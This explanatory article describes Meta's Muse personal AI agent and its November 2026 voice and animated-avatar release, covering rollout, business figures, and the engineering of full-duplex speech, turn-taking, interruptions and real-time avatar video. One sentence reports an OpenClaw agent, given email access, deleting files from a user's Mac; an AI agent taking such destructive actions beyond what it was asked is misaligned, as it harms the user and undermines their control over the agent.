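# Muse Voice, Meta's voice calls and animated avatars for its AI agent

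## What is Muse, and what did Meta release in November 2026?

Muse is a personal AI agent from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026, and at first people communicated with it by text. On 5 November 2026 Meta added voice calls. US users can now talk with Muse in real time and watch an animated character whose lips and expressions follow the speech. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced the feature as Muse Voice.

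An agent, in this sense, is an AI system that not only answers questions but also carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. Every agent runs on a model, a neural network that has learned from large amounts of data to predict what comes next in a sequence. The sequence is made up of tokens, which are pieces of words in a text model and small units of encoded sound in a speech model. Latency, the delay between the end of the user's speech and the start of the reply, starts to matter once people speak to an agent. The avatar is the on-screen character that represents Muse, not the user.

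### An agent with its own computer

Users communicate with Muse in a text thread, either in the Muse app or in WhatsApp. They name their agent, create an avatar for it and choose how it communicates, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. The agent runs on a virtual machine, a complete computer that exists as software on Meta's servers. Each user gets one, either free or with a subscription. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, says this machine holds both the agent and the user's data, including the credentials for any service the user connects. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists its tools as a browser, a file system and a terminal, which is a window for typing commands to a computer. Muse can use these to navigate websites, fill out forms, build small tools, and produce documents, web pages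 and interactive pages such as spending trackers.

For example, to buy something, the user writes what they want. Muse opens the browser on its virtual machine, finds the item and fills out the order form. The user can watch the browser as Muse works. Before paying, Muse sends the user a request for approval. Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, then generates a single-use card number so the real card details stay hidden. If the user closes the app, Muse keeps working in the cloud and sends a message when something changes or when it needs a decision.

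A second program on the same machine, Sentinel, checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user. Meta executives told Axios that they did not want users to have to approve every small step, because people who get too many requests start approving them by reflex. Low-risk tasks that the user has already authorised therefore go ahead without another request.

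NDTV noted that Meta modelled Muse on OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Newsroom America's *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, called Muse a more consumer-friendly version of OpenClaw. OpenClaw had also shown the risks of such agents. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and later described on X how it had deleted files from her Mac. Muse runs on a machine of its own, so it has access to less, at least until its user connects an email account or a bank. A voice call reaches the same agent on the same machine, so a user can assign a task aloud and keep talking while the agent works.

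### From Muse Spark to the Connect demonstration

Muse is also the family name of the models that Meta has released since April 2026, starting with Muse Spark. AlternativeTo's *Meta starts its new Muse AI model family with Muse Spark* described Muse Spark as part of a reset after the weak reception of Llama 4, an earlier Meta model. TechRadar's *I tried Meta’s new Muse Spark AI model* explained that it went first into Meta AI, the company's question-answering assistant, which has its own app and website. Meta added voice conversations to the Meta AI app in May, about half a year before it offered an interruptible voice mode in Muse. Users could interrupt, change the subject or switch languages while the assistant generated images and pulled up links, according to Particle.news' *Meta Pushes Muse Spark Across Apps With New Meta AI Features*.

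Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July, in the same week as Muse Image and Muse Video, two models for making pictures and video (Fortune, 2026). Version 1.3 came out on 2 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Muse itself, which runs on Muse Spark, came out on 8 September.

Meta previewed the agent's voice on 23 September, US time, at Connect, its annual developer conference in Menlo Park, California. Meta's *Save the Date* had scheduled the conference for 23 and 24 September, with an evening keynote, and *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) records that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opened the event with that keynote on the 23rd. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also places him on stage that Wednesday. *能和Muse打视频电话了！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx (智东西), dates the demonstration to 24 September, which is correct in Beijing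 time.

Zuckerberg held a live conversation there with his own Muse, a character named Agrippa in a white robe and a laurel wreath. He said that Meta had trained a new real-time model to animate Muse as it talks, and that users would be able to describe the voice they wanted. He also called Muse the centerpiece of Meta's plans and predicted that billions of people would use it. A company's own demonstration is weak evidence about everyday use, but it shows that a working version existed six weeks before the release.

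On 27 September, *Meta prepares screen viewing and web voice calls for Muse* (Shabanov, 2026) reported that Meta was preparing calls in the browser and had set no date for a wider rollout. On 13 October, Meta released Muse Wonder, first to subscribers. It is a pair of models that are better at remembering earlier conversations and sticking with long tasks. In a statement quoted in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026), Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", meaning one that competes with the best in the field. Two other models, Muse Realtime Voice and Muse Realtime Avatar, produce the speech and the moving picture in a call.

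Some users seem to have had voice before the official date. The fullest account of Meta's earnings call of 21 October is an abridged, AI-assisted Chinese translation on the financial site Eastmoney, 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026). In it, Zuckerberg lists a voice version of Muse among the releases of recent months, though he may have meant a model rather than the calls. Better evidence is a complaint on X that 智东西 cited about half a day after the announcement of 5 November, from a user who had talked to Muse every day since getting the feature, sometimes for more than an hour. Half a day is too short for daily use, so Meta had very probably opened voice to some users earlier, which fits a gradual rollout in late October.

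### The release of 5 November

Meta announced the official release in *Give Your Muse a Voice*. Calls work in the Muse app on mobile phones, on the web and on the Mac. To start one, the user taps the phone icon in the top right corner. Users can choose voice only, the avatar beside the written conversation, or the avatar full screen for something like a face-to-face talk. They can interrupt Muse mid-sentence, choose from hundreds of voices and switch voices at any time. Meta suggests using calls to plan a trip, rehearse a job interview, or give Muse errands while walking or cooking. The announcement doesn't mention a separate price for calls, a limit on their length or a subscription requirement.

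It is less clear how many people had all these features on the first day. *Meta's Muse AI agent gets a voice chat mode* (Gangwar, 2026) reproduces an X post in which Wang wrote that "muse voice is out for everyone in the US!" Meta's announcement that day said that voice and avatars were "rolling out now" in the US "to start". Companies usually say a feature is "rolling out" when they are turning it on for successive batches of accounts. The two statements could both be true if every US user was eligible but some had not yet received the update. Wang's post is therefore not enough to establish when all US users could place a call. Wang also mentioned a "video chat" with Muse, but Meta's announcement describes video of the avatar and does not mention a camera on the user.

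On the day of the release, Blake (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse Gets Real-Time Voice and Expressive Avatars, Not in Canada Yet* that Canadians could not use voice and that the Canadian App Store did not carry Muse. Two weeks earlier, in Veiga's paraphrase, Zuckerberg had told analysts that more than 10 million people "in the U.S. and Canada" had set up Muse accounts. Both can be true if Canadians reach Muse through the web or WhatsApp, but neither Meta nor Blake offers that explanation.

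Meta also plans to bring voice to its AI glasses and the Muse Charm, a small gadget with a screen on which the user sees and talks to the animated agent. Newsroom America compared the Charm to a smartwatch without a strap, and Parekh compared it to something for a keychain. Zuckerberg said on the earnings call that Muse would reach the glasses in November, and 字母榜's *Muse刚火，小扎就催它挣钱了* (2026) gave December as the planned delivery month for the Charm. Those dates are for Muse in general. Meta said on 5 November only that spoken conversations on the two devices were "coming soon".

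### How Meta means to earn from Muse

Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but Muse has no ads. Meta instead sells Muse subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, which Wang told Axios help cover the computing costs of heavy users. He expected the free version to be enough for the vast majority of users.

Meta has larger hopes for shopping. Zuckerberg told investors that merchants would pay Meta a commission on sales made through Muse, according to 东方财富网. Shopping was already the most common use. More than a quarter of users had used Muse for it, and the average order, including travel, was over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask Stripe for a higher credit limit. Meta's existing apps earn several hundred dollars a year from the average American user. Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more than that per person, a forecast also reported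 in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026), but he said it would take time.

Muse currently loses money because it needs so much computing power. Zuckerberg gave this as one reason Meta had not yet expanded it beyond North America, according to IT之家's *Meta CEO扎克伯格：长期烧钱的Muse和Reality Labs终于盈利在望* (2026). He expects each unit of computing to do more than ten times as much work within a year, and expects high profits some years later if the gains continue. Generating live speech and video throughout a call presumably costs much more than generating a few lines of text, which would offset some of those gains.

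Outside estimates of Muse's reach come mainly from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app downloads. TechCrunch reported its figures in a story that Ammon News republished as *Meta’s Muse hits 10M US downloads in 40 days* (2026). Muse had 10.9 million downloads in its first 40 days, 10.2 million of them in the United States, a pace that only 11 other apps had matched. In their first 40 days, ChatGPT's app had 3.7 million US downloads, Grok's had 500,000 and Claude's had 200,000, according to *Meta’s Muse app tops 10 million US downloads in 40 days* (Mendes, 2026).

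The comparison makes Muse look somewhat better than it should. ChatGPT's app spread across many countries at once and reached about 15 million downloads worldwide in its first 40 days. Meta can promote a new app to the 3.6 billion people who use its other services every day. Sensor Tower estimates that Meta spent 39% of its advertising budget on Muse in October, up from 23% in September.

Advertising can increase downloads more easily than regular use, so usage figures are more informative. After 14 days, 23% of US users were still active, compared with an average of 16% for rival AI apps. Sensor Tower estimated that Muse had 2.5 million daily users on 16 October, about a quarter of its roughly 10 million accounts. Zuckerberg gave the same share for users who open Muse on any given day, which makes both figures somewhat more credible.

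These figures all predate the general release of voice, so they don't measure whether people want to talk to Muse. 智东西 still sees commercial logic in the feature, arguing that a character with a voice and a face gives users a sense of company, and that users who are already chatting with it can ask it to do their shopping in the same conversation.

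## How does Muse hold a spoken conversation?

People leave very little time between turns in conversation. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) reports an average gap of about 200 milliseconds between yes-or-no questions and their answers across ten languages. Each language's average was within roughly a quarter of a second of that figure. Preparing even one word takes a speaker longer than 200 milliseconds, so listeners must predict where a sentence will end and plan their answer while the other person is still talking. A computer that starts work only after the sentence ends will seem slow.

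Muse's speech runs on a model called Muse Realtime Voice, and Meta has published little about how it works. Other companies and researchers have described their own systems in more detail, which helps in judging what Meta's statements imply.

### The older design and its delays

Older voice assistants chain several programs together in what is called a cascade. A speech recogniser turns the user's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a component that manages the dialogue.

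Suppose a user asks, "Is the science museum open on Monday?" The phone sends the sound to a server in small pieces, and the recogniser transcribes each piece as it arrives. Most of the text is ready before the user reaches "Monday", but the recogniser still needs a moment to finish the last word. DataNorth's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe* puts this delay at 0.43 seconds for Cartesia's Ink-2 and 0.16 seconds for Muse Voice Transcribe, which Meta released in September 2026. The language model then produces its first few words, and the text-to-speech program starts turning them into sound. *VibeVoice-Realtime-0.5B* reports that a small Microsoft model takes about 0.3 seconds to produce its first sound, depending on the hardware. The table adds up these figures, with assumed values for the language model and the network.

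| Step | With Ink-2 | With Muse Voice Transcribe |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the transcript | 430 ms | 160 ms |
| Write the first words of the reply (assumed) | 300 ms | 300 ms |
| Produce the first sound | 300 ms | 300 ms |
| Send data both ways over the network (assumed) | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Total | 1,130 ms | 860 ms |

Even the faster version takes more than four times as long as a person to reply. The true delay could be longer, because a speech recogniser can finish a transcript before the system detects that the user has stopped talking.

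These totals also depend on streaming generation, in which each program starts before the previous one has finished. A language model that writes 50 tokens a second takes one second to write a 50-token reply, and without streaming the user would hear nothing during that second. Apple's *SpeakStream*, published in July 2025, describes a text-to-speech model that avoids this wait. Its training data alternates pieces of text with the matching pieces of speech, so the model learns to speak the first words while later ones are still arriving. Apple found that the model matched the quality of systems that receive the whole text first.

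Besides being slow, a cascade loses the speaker's tone of voice. The language model receives only a transcript, and "fine" is transcribed the same way whether the speaker is pleased or annoyed. The text-to-speech program must then work out from the written reply how it should sound. But a cascade lets a company use its strongest text model and replace any component separately, and it leaves a written record that other software can check. These are considerable advantages for an agent whose main job is to carry out tasks.

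### Predicting speech directly

The alternative is a model that works with sound directly. An encoder cuts the recording into short frames and represents each with one or more speech tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of sounds. The model predicts new tokens, and a decoder turns them into audio. The tokens can preserve pitch, pace and accent along with the words, so the model can detect how a user said something and vary its own delivery.

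Sound needs far more tokens than text, however. Moshi, an open speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai released in 2024, uses eight tokens for each 80-millisecond frame, or 1,000 tokens for ten seconds of speech. Those ten seconds might contain 25 words, which a text model could represent with 30 or 40 tokens. A speech model has to process a much longer sequence to express the same thought, which makes good reasoning harder.

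Many designs deal with this by keeping some text in the process. Moshi predicts words slightly ahead of their sound. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) divides the work between a "thinker" model that writes the words and a "talker" model that speaks them. The text runs three frames ahead of the audio, which would be 240 milliseconds at Moshi's frame length. Cascades and direct speech models are therefore less sharply divided than their names suggest.

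### Taking turns or listening throughout

A model can generate excellent speech but be unable to hear while it talks. Engineers call this half duplex, after radios on which only one person can transmit at a time. A full-duplex system listens and speaks at the same time, as people do on the telephone.

*D2* (2026) treats a conversation as a series of units, each with some sound from the user, X, and the model's output, Y. The model predicts each output from everything the user has said so far and everything the model itself has already produced:

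P(Y | X) = ∏ᵢ P(Yᵢ | X₁…Xᵢ, Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁)

Half-duplex and full-duplex models differ in the length of a unit. In a half-duplex model, a unit is a complete turn, so a ten-second question is one unit and the model produces nothing until it ends. *D2*'s full-duplex model uses units as short as 80 to 100 milliseconds, which divides the same question into 100 or more. During each unit, the model can speak or stay silent.

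This allows ordinary habits of conversation such as interruption and backchanneling, which *Noise Adaptive Streaming Audio-Visual Speech Token Enhancement* (2026) identifies as behaviours that turn-based models handle badly. Backchannels are the small sounds, such as "mm-hm", that listeners make to show attention without asking for a turn. A half-duplex model cannot make these sounds while the user is speaking, and a simple detector may treat the user's "mm-hm" as an interruption.

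A company can get some of the same behaviour without a full-duplex model. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics* describes full duplex as a property of how a system functions, which several architectures can provide. For example, a separate control program can start and stop the speech of a turn-based model. In Moshi and similar systems, the speech model itself learns when to talk. A user might find it hard to tell these two approaches apart in a short call.

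### How researchers train a full-duplex model

Most recorded speech is poorly suited to teaching a model when to talk. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) sorts training data by how much of a conversation it preserves. Ordinary single-channel recordings teach a model to connect sounds with words, and spoken questions paired with answers teach it to reply aloud. Only recordings with each speaker on a separate, synchronised channel directly teach it what one person does while the other is talking. These recordings require two people, suitable equipment, precise timing and privacy safeguards, and according to the survey they cost about ten times as much per hour as single-channel speech.

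*DuplexChat* (Nakata, Saito and Saruwatari, 2026) gets around the shortage by using public podcasts. Its software cleans up the audio, identifies who is speaking when, extracts passages with two speakers and separates the voices into two channels. This produced 282,634 hours of English, or about 32 years of conversation, and 132,723 hours of Japanese. According to the paper's analysis, the collection contains the turn-taking patterns of human dialogue. However, voices are hardest to separate when people talk over each other, and a full-duplex model has the most to learn from those moments.

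*An LLM Is All You Need* uses artificial conversations instead. Each training example for the talker consists of synthetic speech and a transcript that marks when every word and silence occurs. The transcript has the exact format that the thinker would produce in a real conversation, so the talker can train without the thinker. Of 60,926 examples, only 36,996, or 61%, passed the filters. The filters removed examples if the audio and transcript had different lengths, the speech was too garbled for a recogniser to match even roughly to the transcript, there was sound before the first word, or the voice sample was unusable. The remaining set is small for training a speech model, but the talker inherits earlier training from Moshi through PersonaPlex, another full-duplex model.

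*How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) describes training a model in stages of increasing difficulty. The model first learns to transcribe speech and to read text aloud as it arrives. It then learns to answer spoken questions in text, then in text and speech together, and finally to hold a full-duplex conversation. Special tokens mark when either side is waiting and when the user interrupts. The model learns to predict these tokens just as it predicts words and sounds, so it learns when to wait and stop as part of the same task as answering.

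Imitating examples does not necessarily produce good timing, so *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics* adds reinforcement learning. The model generates several possible continuations for each stretch of dialogue, and training strengthens the ones that earn a higher reward, so it learns when to begin, pause or end an answer.

### What Meta has disclosed about Muse Realtime Voice

In its 5 November announcement, Meta names the model, Muse Realtime Voice, and promises that users will hear responses right away. The announcement links to a post on Meta's research site, *Bringing Your Muse to Life*, for technical detail. The Chinese outlet IT之家 reports in *Meta给AI装上“脸”和“嗓子* (2026) that the model generates what to say and how to say it at the same time. Another Chinese outlet, 智东西, draws on a technical post that Meta published around its September conference. It adds that the speech tokens become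 the sound of Muse's voice and drive the model that animates the avatar.

This makes a simple cascade unlikely, because in a cascade the language model generates the words and a separate program determines how they sound. But the accounts fit more than one design. Modern text-to-speech programs often generate speech tokens too, and those tokens encode both words and tone. Muse could therefore work like the thinker and talker, with one model writing the reply and Muse Realtime Voice speaking it.

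The response time doesn't show whether Muse uses a cascade. IT之家 reports a delay of about 870 milliseconds from the end of the user's speech to the first sound and picture, almost the same as the faster cascade in the worked example. Muse also has to generate video in that time, so its voice alone may be ready sooner.

It is also unclear whether Muse is full duplex. Meta says the avatar reacts while the user talks, so some part of the system processes the user's speech before the turn is over. That part could be a separate program that controls only the avatar's expressions. The user's ability to interrupt Muse is also weak evidence, since a turn-based model with a voice detector can offer it. Stronger evidence would be Muse murmuring agreement during a user's long story, or continuing its own sentence when the user murmurs agreement. Neither Meta's announcement nor the two press accounts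 describes either behavior.

The announcement and the press accounts also leave out the voice model's size, its training data, and how it works with the model that runs the agent. A voice model has to respond in under a second, while an agent may need several minutes to compare flights. Meta says that Muse carries out errands in the background while the conversation continues. But if a smaller, faster model handles the conversation, Muse's spoken answers could be less reliable than its written ones. Meta would have to publish a comparison of the two to show whether this happens.

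### Knowing when the user has finished

No fixed period of silence works well both for users who pause mid-request and for those who have finished speaking. Suppose a user says, "Book a table for Friday," pauses for half a second, and adds, "at seven." A system that replies after 300 milliseconds of silence will cut the user off. One that waits for 800 milliseconds will catch the rest of the request, but it will add that delay to every reply, even when a question was obviously complete. "Book a table for Friday" is already grammatically complete, so the speaker's intonation may be the only clue that more is coming.

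Endpointing means deciding whether a speaker has finished or only paused. Meta has described it publicly in most detail for Muse Voice Transcribe, the recogniser from the worked example. *Introducing Muse Voice Transcribe* (2026) presents Transcribe as a first milestone in Meta's work on real-time voice models. The announcement of Muse's calls doesn't mention Transcribe, so the calls may not use it. 9to5Mac reports that Transcribe powers dictation on the Mac.

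According to DataNorth, the recogniser receives sound in short chunks, and after each one it either waits for more or writes the next word. Waiting gives it more evidence but delays the text. In "I'd like to see their menu", for example, "their" sounds like "there", and the word "menu" makes the spelling clear. Meta trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewards both accuracy and speed, so it waits longer only when a word is difficult. Meta calls this adaptive delay.

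The model marks the end of a turn by writing a token, and it labels who is speaking in the same way. Unlike a silence timer, it has therefore processed the words and sound leading up to the end of the turn.

Meta reports a word error rate of 3.1% for the final transcript. This is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words the person said. Seven competing systems had rates between 3.4% and 4.0%. As of 1 September, Meta ranked first on the streaming test run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company.

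The lead in accuracy is small. If errors fell at random, a 20-word request would have a 53% chance of containing no errors at a 3.1% error rate, and a 50% chance at 3.4%. Real errors tend to cluster in difficult passages, so both systems probably get more requests entirely right than this. Users would be more likely to notice the difference in delay shown in the worked example, because it affects every reply.

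Neither number measures how often the model mistakes a pause for the end of a turn. This mistake does little harm in dictation, where the text can continue after the pause, but in a call it makes the agent start talking over the user.

Transcribe can also tell more than 20 speakers apart, a task called diarization. Across three sets of test recordings, its average error rate was 17.5%, compared with 21.1% to 28.6% for five other systems. This rate measures how much of the speaking time a system misses, falsely detects or assigns to the wrong person, so it isn't comparable with the word error rate. It does suggest that identifying speakers remains much harder than recognising words, and a voice agent needs to do both when other people are in the room.

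### One interruption, step by step

Meta hasn't explained in its announcement how Muse handles interruptions, but any system of this kind faces the same problems. Suppose Muse is describing three hotels, spending four seconds on each. Just after it finishes the second, the user asks, "What does that last one cost?"

When Muse speaks through the phone's loudspeaker, the microphone picks up its voice along with the user's. Without some correction, Muse would treat its own voice as an interruption and stop talking. The usual remedy is echo cancellation. The phone has a copy of the signal it sends to the loudspeaker, and it continually estimates how the loudspeaker and the room change that signal before it reaches the microphone. It then subtracts the estimated echo from the recording, which should leave only the user's voice and any background noise. Headphones avoid most of the problem because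 little of Muse's voice reaches the microphone.

The system next has to distinguish speech from a slammed door or a running tap. A detector can wait for perhaps 200 milliseconds of continuous speech before it reacts. A shorter wait causes more false alarms, and a longer one makes Muse talk over the user. A television is harder to filter out because it produces real speech. The detector also has to ignore an encouraging "mm-hm", which requires some understanding of what the user said.

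*Noise Adaptive Streaming Audio-Visual Speech Token Enhancement* instead uses video of the speaker to repair noise-damaged speech tokens before they reach the dialogue model, and leaves that model unchanged. Muse could do this only if it had a camera view of the user.

Once the system recognises a real interruption, the server has to stop generating speech, and the phone has to discard any audio it has received but not yet played. If only the server stopped, Muse would keep talking until the phone ran out of stored audio. If detection took 200 milliseconds and the signal took another 50 to cross the network, Muse would talk over the user for about a quarter of a second, as people do when someone interrupts them.

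The system must also track what the user has heard. A server can generate speech faster than the phone plays it, so eight seconds into a twelve-second reply, it may already have generated the whole reply. Its record of the conversation then includes three hotels when the user has heard only two. If the user asks the price of "that last one", a model that relies on the full record will give the price of the third hotel instead of the second. To avoid this, the phone can report how many seconds it has played, and the server can match that time to a word and delete everything after it from the record.

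A full-duplex model needs less of this bookkeeping. It produces speech in short frames at about playback speed, so its record of what it said ends close to where the sound stopped. It also needs no separate signal to stop talking, because it receives the user's voice while speaking and can predict silence for the next frame.

The system can also make the opposite error. If it deletes words from the record that the user did hear, the model will repeat them. An early user of Muse complained of such repetition after interruptions, although other faults could also cause it.

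## How is the talking avatar generated?

When a user turns the avatar on, a second model, Muse Realtime Avatar, generates the video. According to IT之家, Meta says the model outputs 25 frames a second at 448 by 768 pixels. The picture is upright and shaped roughly like a phone screen, and the model has to generate about 8.6 million pixels a second.

Meta's earlier video model, Muse Video, makes clips with their own sound, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*. But a clip generator works under much easier conditions than a live avatar, because it can spend minutes on ten seconds of video and the user can throw away a bad result and try again.

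### Why live video is harder than a clip

A live model has a deadline for every frame. It can miss one slightly, because the phone keeps a small buffer of frames it has received but not yet shown, but on average it has to keep up. A model that takes 44 milliseconds per frame instead of 40 will be six seconds behind after one minute of video.

A live model also has to work without knowing what comes next. A clip generator can process all 250 frames of a ten-second clip at once and adjust the early ones to suit the late ones. When a live model generates the early frames of a call, nobody has yet spoken the words that go with frame 250. The missing speech matters because faces and hands often move before the sound. In the word "two", the lips round for the vowel while the tongue is still producing the "t", and a speaker's hand usually starts to rise before the word it emphasises. *MIBURI* (Mughal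 and colleagues, 2026) notes that the methods that generate natural gestures depend on future speech and run slowly.

While Muse is speaking, the system can partly work around this, because a voice model can generate sound faster than the phone plays it. If the system delays the sound by 200 milliseconds, the avatar model has five frames' worth of upcoming speech to work from, but every reply starts 200 milliseconds later. This doesn't work while the user is speaking, because the user's upcoming speech doesn't exist yet.

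The last difficulty, drift, takes longer to appear. Each new frame builds on earlier ones, so their mistakes carry over. If a cheek comes out slightly too bright, the next frame starts from that error. Over a few minutes, the colours can become garish, the teeth can blur together, and the face can turn into a different one. Most clips end before anyone would notice, but an hour-long Muse call has 90,000 frames, and at least one early user has reported longer calls.

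### From noise to a picture

Most current video generators are diffusion models. To train one, engineers mix a real video, x₀, with random noise, ε, and teach a neural network to work out what to remove. A common recipe for the mixture is:

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

Here t runs from 0, the clean video, to 1, pure noise. To make a new video, the model starts at t = 1 and moves towards t = 0. At each step the network estimates the direction towards a clean video, and the program moves a short way in that direction. For a talking avatar, the network also receives the speech and a picture of the character at every step.

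The steps have to be small because almost any expression could lie beneath pure noise. The network's best single guess at first is a blurry average of them all. Each step leaves fewer possible expressions, so the next guess is sharper. An ordinary diffusion model might take 50 steps to finish a picture.

To reduce computation, these models usually operate on a compressed form of the video. A typical encoder shrinks the height and width eightfold, which would turn one of Muse's frames into a 56-by-96 grid of 5,376 positions, each holding a short list of numbers. A decoder later converts the grid back into pixels.

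HeyGen, a company that sells avatar videos, describes such an arrangement for its Avatar V. The first model generates compressed, low-resolution video from the audio and the person's reference material, with an emphasis on movement and lip sync. The second model adds detail, especially around the face and mouth, where people notice faults soonest. The decoder then releases frames in chunks before the whole video is complete. This shortens the wait, but a live call also requires the first model to generate video before the rest of the audio is available.

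### Working in short blocks

The usual solution is to generate the video in short blocks. The model makes each block from the matching speech and the frames it has already produced. Engineers call such a model causal because no block depends on later speech or frames. *Voice agents with Realtime Video* (Primas, 2026) lists causal generation, stability in long sessions and synchronisation among the main engineering problems of live avatars. Primas is the chief technology officer of LemonSlice, which builds such avatars.

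A live diffusion model has to reach a good picture in very few passes of the network. At Muse's frame rate, a block of 12 frames lasts 480 milliseconds. If one pass over a block takes 60 milliseconds, 50 passes take three seconds, more than six times as long as the block will play. Four passes take 240 milliseconds, which leaves half of the time for decoding, compression and other work.

The standard way to get this speed is distillation, in which engineers use the slow model as a teacher to train a faster student. In the simplest version, the student learns to reach in one step the point the teacher reaches in a dozen small ones. The student's pictures then tend to be soft, because it is again predicting an average. A newer method, distribution matching, compares the student's videos as a group with the kind of video the teacher would make, and corrects the student where the two differ.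 Because the student doesn't have to copy any particular video, it can produce one sharp expression, as long as the teacher might have produced it too.

*Live Avatar*, which Huang and colleagues published in December 2025, uses distribution matching on a network with 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. A network of that size is slow even with few steps, so the system spreads the steps over several chips. The first chip does the first step, passes the block to the second chip, and starts on the next block. If each of four steps took 200 milliseconds, one chip would need 800 milliseconds per block and would fall behind. Four chips would finish a block every 200 milliseconds. Each block would still take 800 milliseconds to go through all four steps, so the extra chips raise the frame rate without making the first frame arrive sooner.

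### Keeping the same face

Part of the drift comes from training. A model trained to continue real videos always starts from flawless frames. In a call it has to continue its own frames, which contain small faults it has never learned to handle. Engineers can reduce this mismatch between training and calls by having the model generate several blocks in a row during training, each from the one before, and correcting it on the whole sequence. This trains it to recover from its own errors.

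Developers often turn a clip generator into a live one in stages, first making it causal and then distilling it to run in fewer steps. According to ComfyUI Wiki's *Avatar-Forever* (2026), a failure in an early stage compounds in the later ones, and the distillation itself degrades the picture. The article introduces Avatar-Forever, a live avatar system from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, ByteDance and AMD, which uses a method called ForeverCache to stream video of effectively unlimited length.

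Another remedy is to keep a reference picture of the character permanently in the model's memory. A model cannot hold an hour of frames, so it usually keeps the most recent ones and discards the rest. The reference picture gives it one image of the face that never deteriorates. *Live Avatar* keeps such a picture and repeatedly recalibrates the character's appearance against it. HeyGen gives its model many reference tokens instead of one compact summary of the person, to preserve details such as the teeth, skin and rhythm of speech.

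A small calculation shows why anchoring helps so much. Let dₙ be how far the brightness of the face has strayed after n blocks, b the error that each block adds, and k the share of the accumulated error that the anchor removes each time:

dₙ₊₁ = (1 − k)·dₙ + b

Suppose each 480-millisecond block makes the face 0.1 percentage points too bright (b = 0.1). A minute contains 125 blocks, so without an anchor (k = 0) the face is 12.5 points too bright after one minute and 25 after two. If the anchor removes a tenth of the error at each block (k = 0.1), the error levels off at b/k, or 1 point, however long the call lasts. Real errors are less regular, but the anchor limits them in the same way. If the anchor is too strong, the face keeps returning to its reference picture and looks stiff. A single frontal portrait also has no information about the back of the head.

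Muse's default character is a cartoon, which may be easier to animate than a likeness of a real person. Viewers know what skin and teeth look like and quickly notice when they change, but a cartoon has few such details to get wrong.

### Drawing the picture or moving a puppet

A model can avoid visual drift altogether by generating only the character's movement and leaving the drawing to ordinary computer graphics, as in a video game. The character is then a digital puppet with a fixed surface, so its appearance cannot drift during the call. The model also has far less to generate. At 25 frames a second, a puppet with 100 controls for its joints and face needs 2,500 numbers a second, compared with 8.6 million pixels a second for generated video.

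MIBURI takes this approach. It encodes the movement of different body parts as tokens at several levels of detail, then predicts those tokens one after another during a spoken conversation. *LiveGesture* (Saleem et al., 2026) also converts the movement of each body region into tokens, and a second module coordinates the regions so that, for instance, the arms and torso move together. It uses no future speech and can run for any length of time. Mughal and colleagues criticise older conversational characters for stiff, repetitive motion, so generating movement remains difficult even when drawing the character is not.

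Meta's system probably generates the picture directly. IT之家 reports that Muse Realtime Avatar produces lips, expressions and body movements in real time and that the system streams finished video at a fixed resolution. Users can replace the default character with a person, an animal or something else. A puppet system would need a body with working joints for each one, while a picture-based system can start from a single image. This evidence is not conclusive, because a server could also animate a puppet and stream the result as video.

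### One set of tokens for sound and picture

The speech tokens that become Muse's voice also drive the avatar's lips, expression and gestures, according to IT之家 and 智东西.

With shared tokens, the avatar model receives the words and the tone directly. If Muse says "great" in a flat voice, the flatness is in the tokens and can also appear in the face. The alternative is to finish the sound first and have the avatar model analyse it, but that adds a step, and the model has to recover the words and tone from the sound.

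Shared tokens also help with timing. In Moshi, an open speech model, one set of tokens covers 80 milliseconds, which is exactly two video frames at 25 frames a second. Muse's tokens may cover a different length of time, but the system still wouldn't have to estimate which frames belong to which sound.

According to an International Telecommunication Union recommendation for television, people notice a mismatch between sound and picture when the sound is about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late. Early sound is therefore noticeable at little more than one of Muse's frames. One user on X told Zuckerberg that Muse's avatar stayed in sync with its voice, and 智东西 found that others also considered the match natural. These are first impressions from people who chose to post. One of the recordings shows the character in a small round portrait, where a slight mismatch would be hard to see.

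The tokens do not fully determine the face's movements. A person can say the same sentence in the same tone while looking at the listener or at the ceiling. The avatar model has to choose among many suitable movements, and it can learn which ones look natural only from its training videos. Meta promises "subtle expressions and gestures" that match the tone of the conversation. This is a sensible aim because small movements suit many sentences, while a large gesture at the wrong word would be conspicuous.

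### What happens in 870 milliseconds

The delay of about 870 milliseconds before Muse's first sound and picture equals about 22 frames. The table shows one way this delay could add up in a system with 12-frame blocks. All the individual values are assumptions.

| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| Decide that the user has finished | 200 ms |
| Generate speech tokens for the first block | 200 ms |
| Generate and decode the first block of video | 300 ms |
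| Send data both ways over the network | 100 ms |
| Hold a small reserve on the phone | 70 ms |
| Total | 870 ms |

With blocks of 24 frames, the system would need twice as much speech before it could start generating the picture, and generation would take about twice as long, raising the total delay to almost 1.4 seconds. Very short blocks shorten the delay, but they give the model less speech to work from at a time and create more joins where errors can enter.

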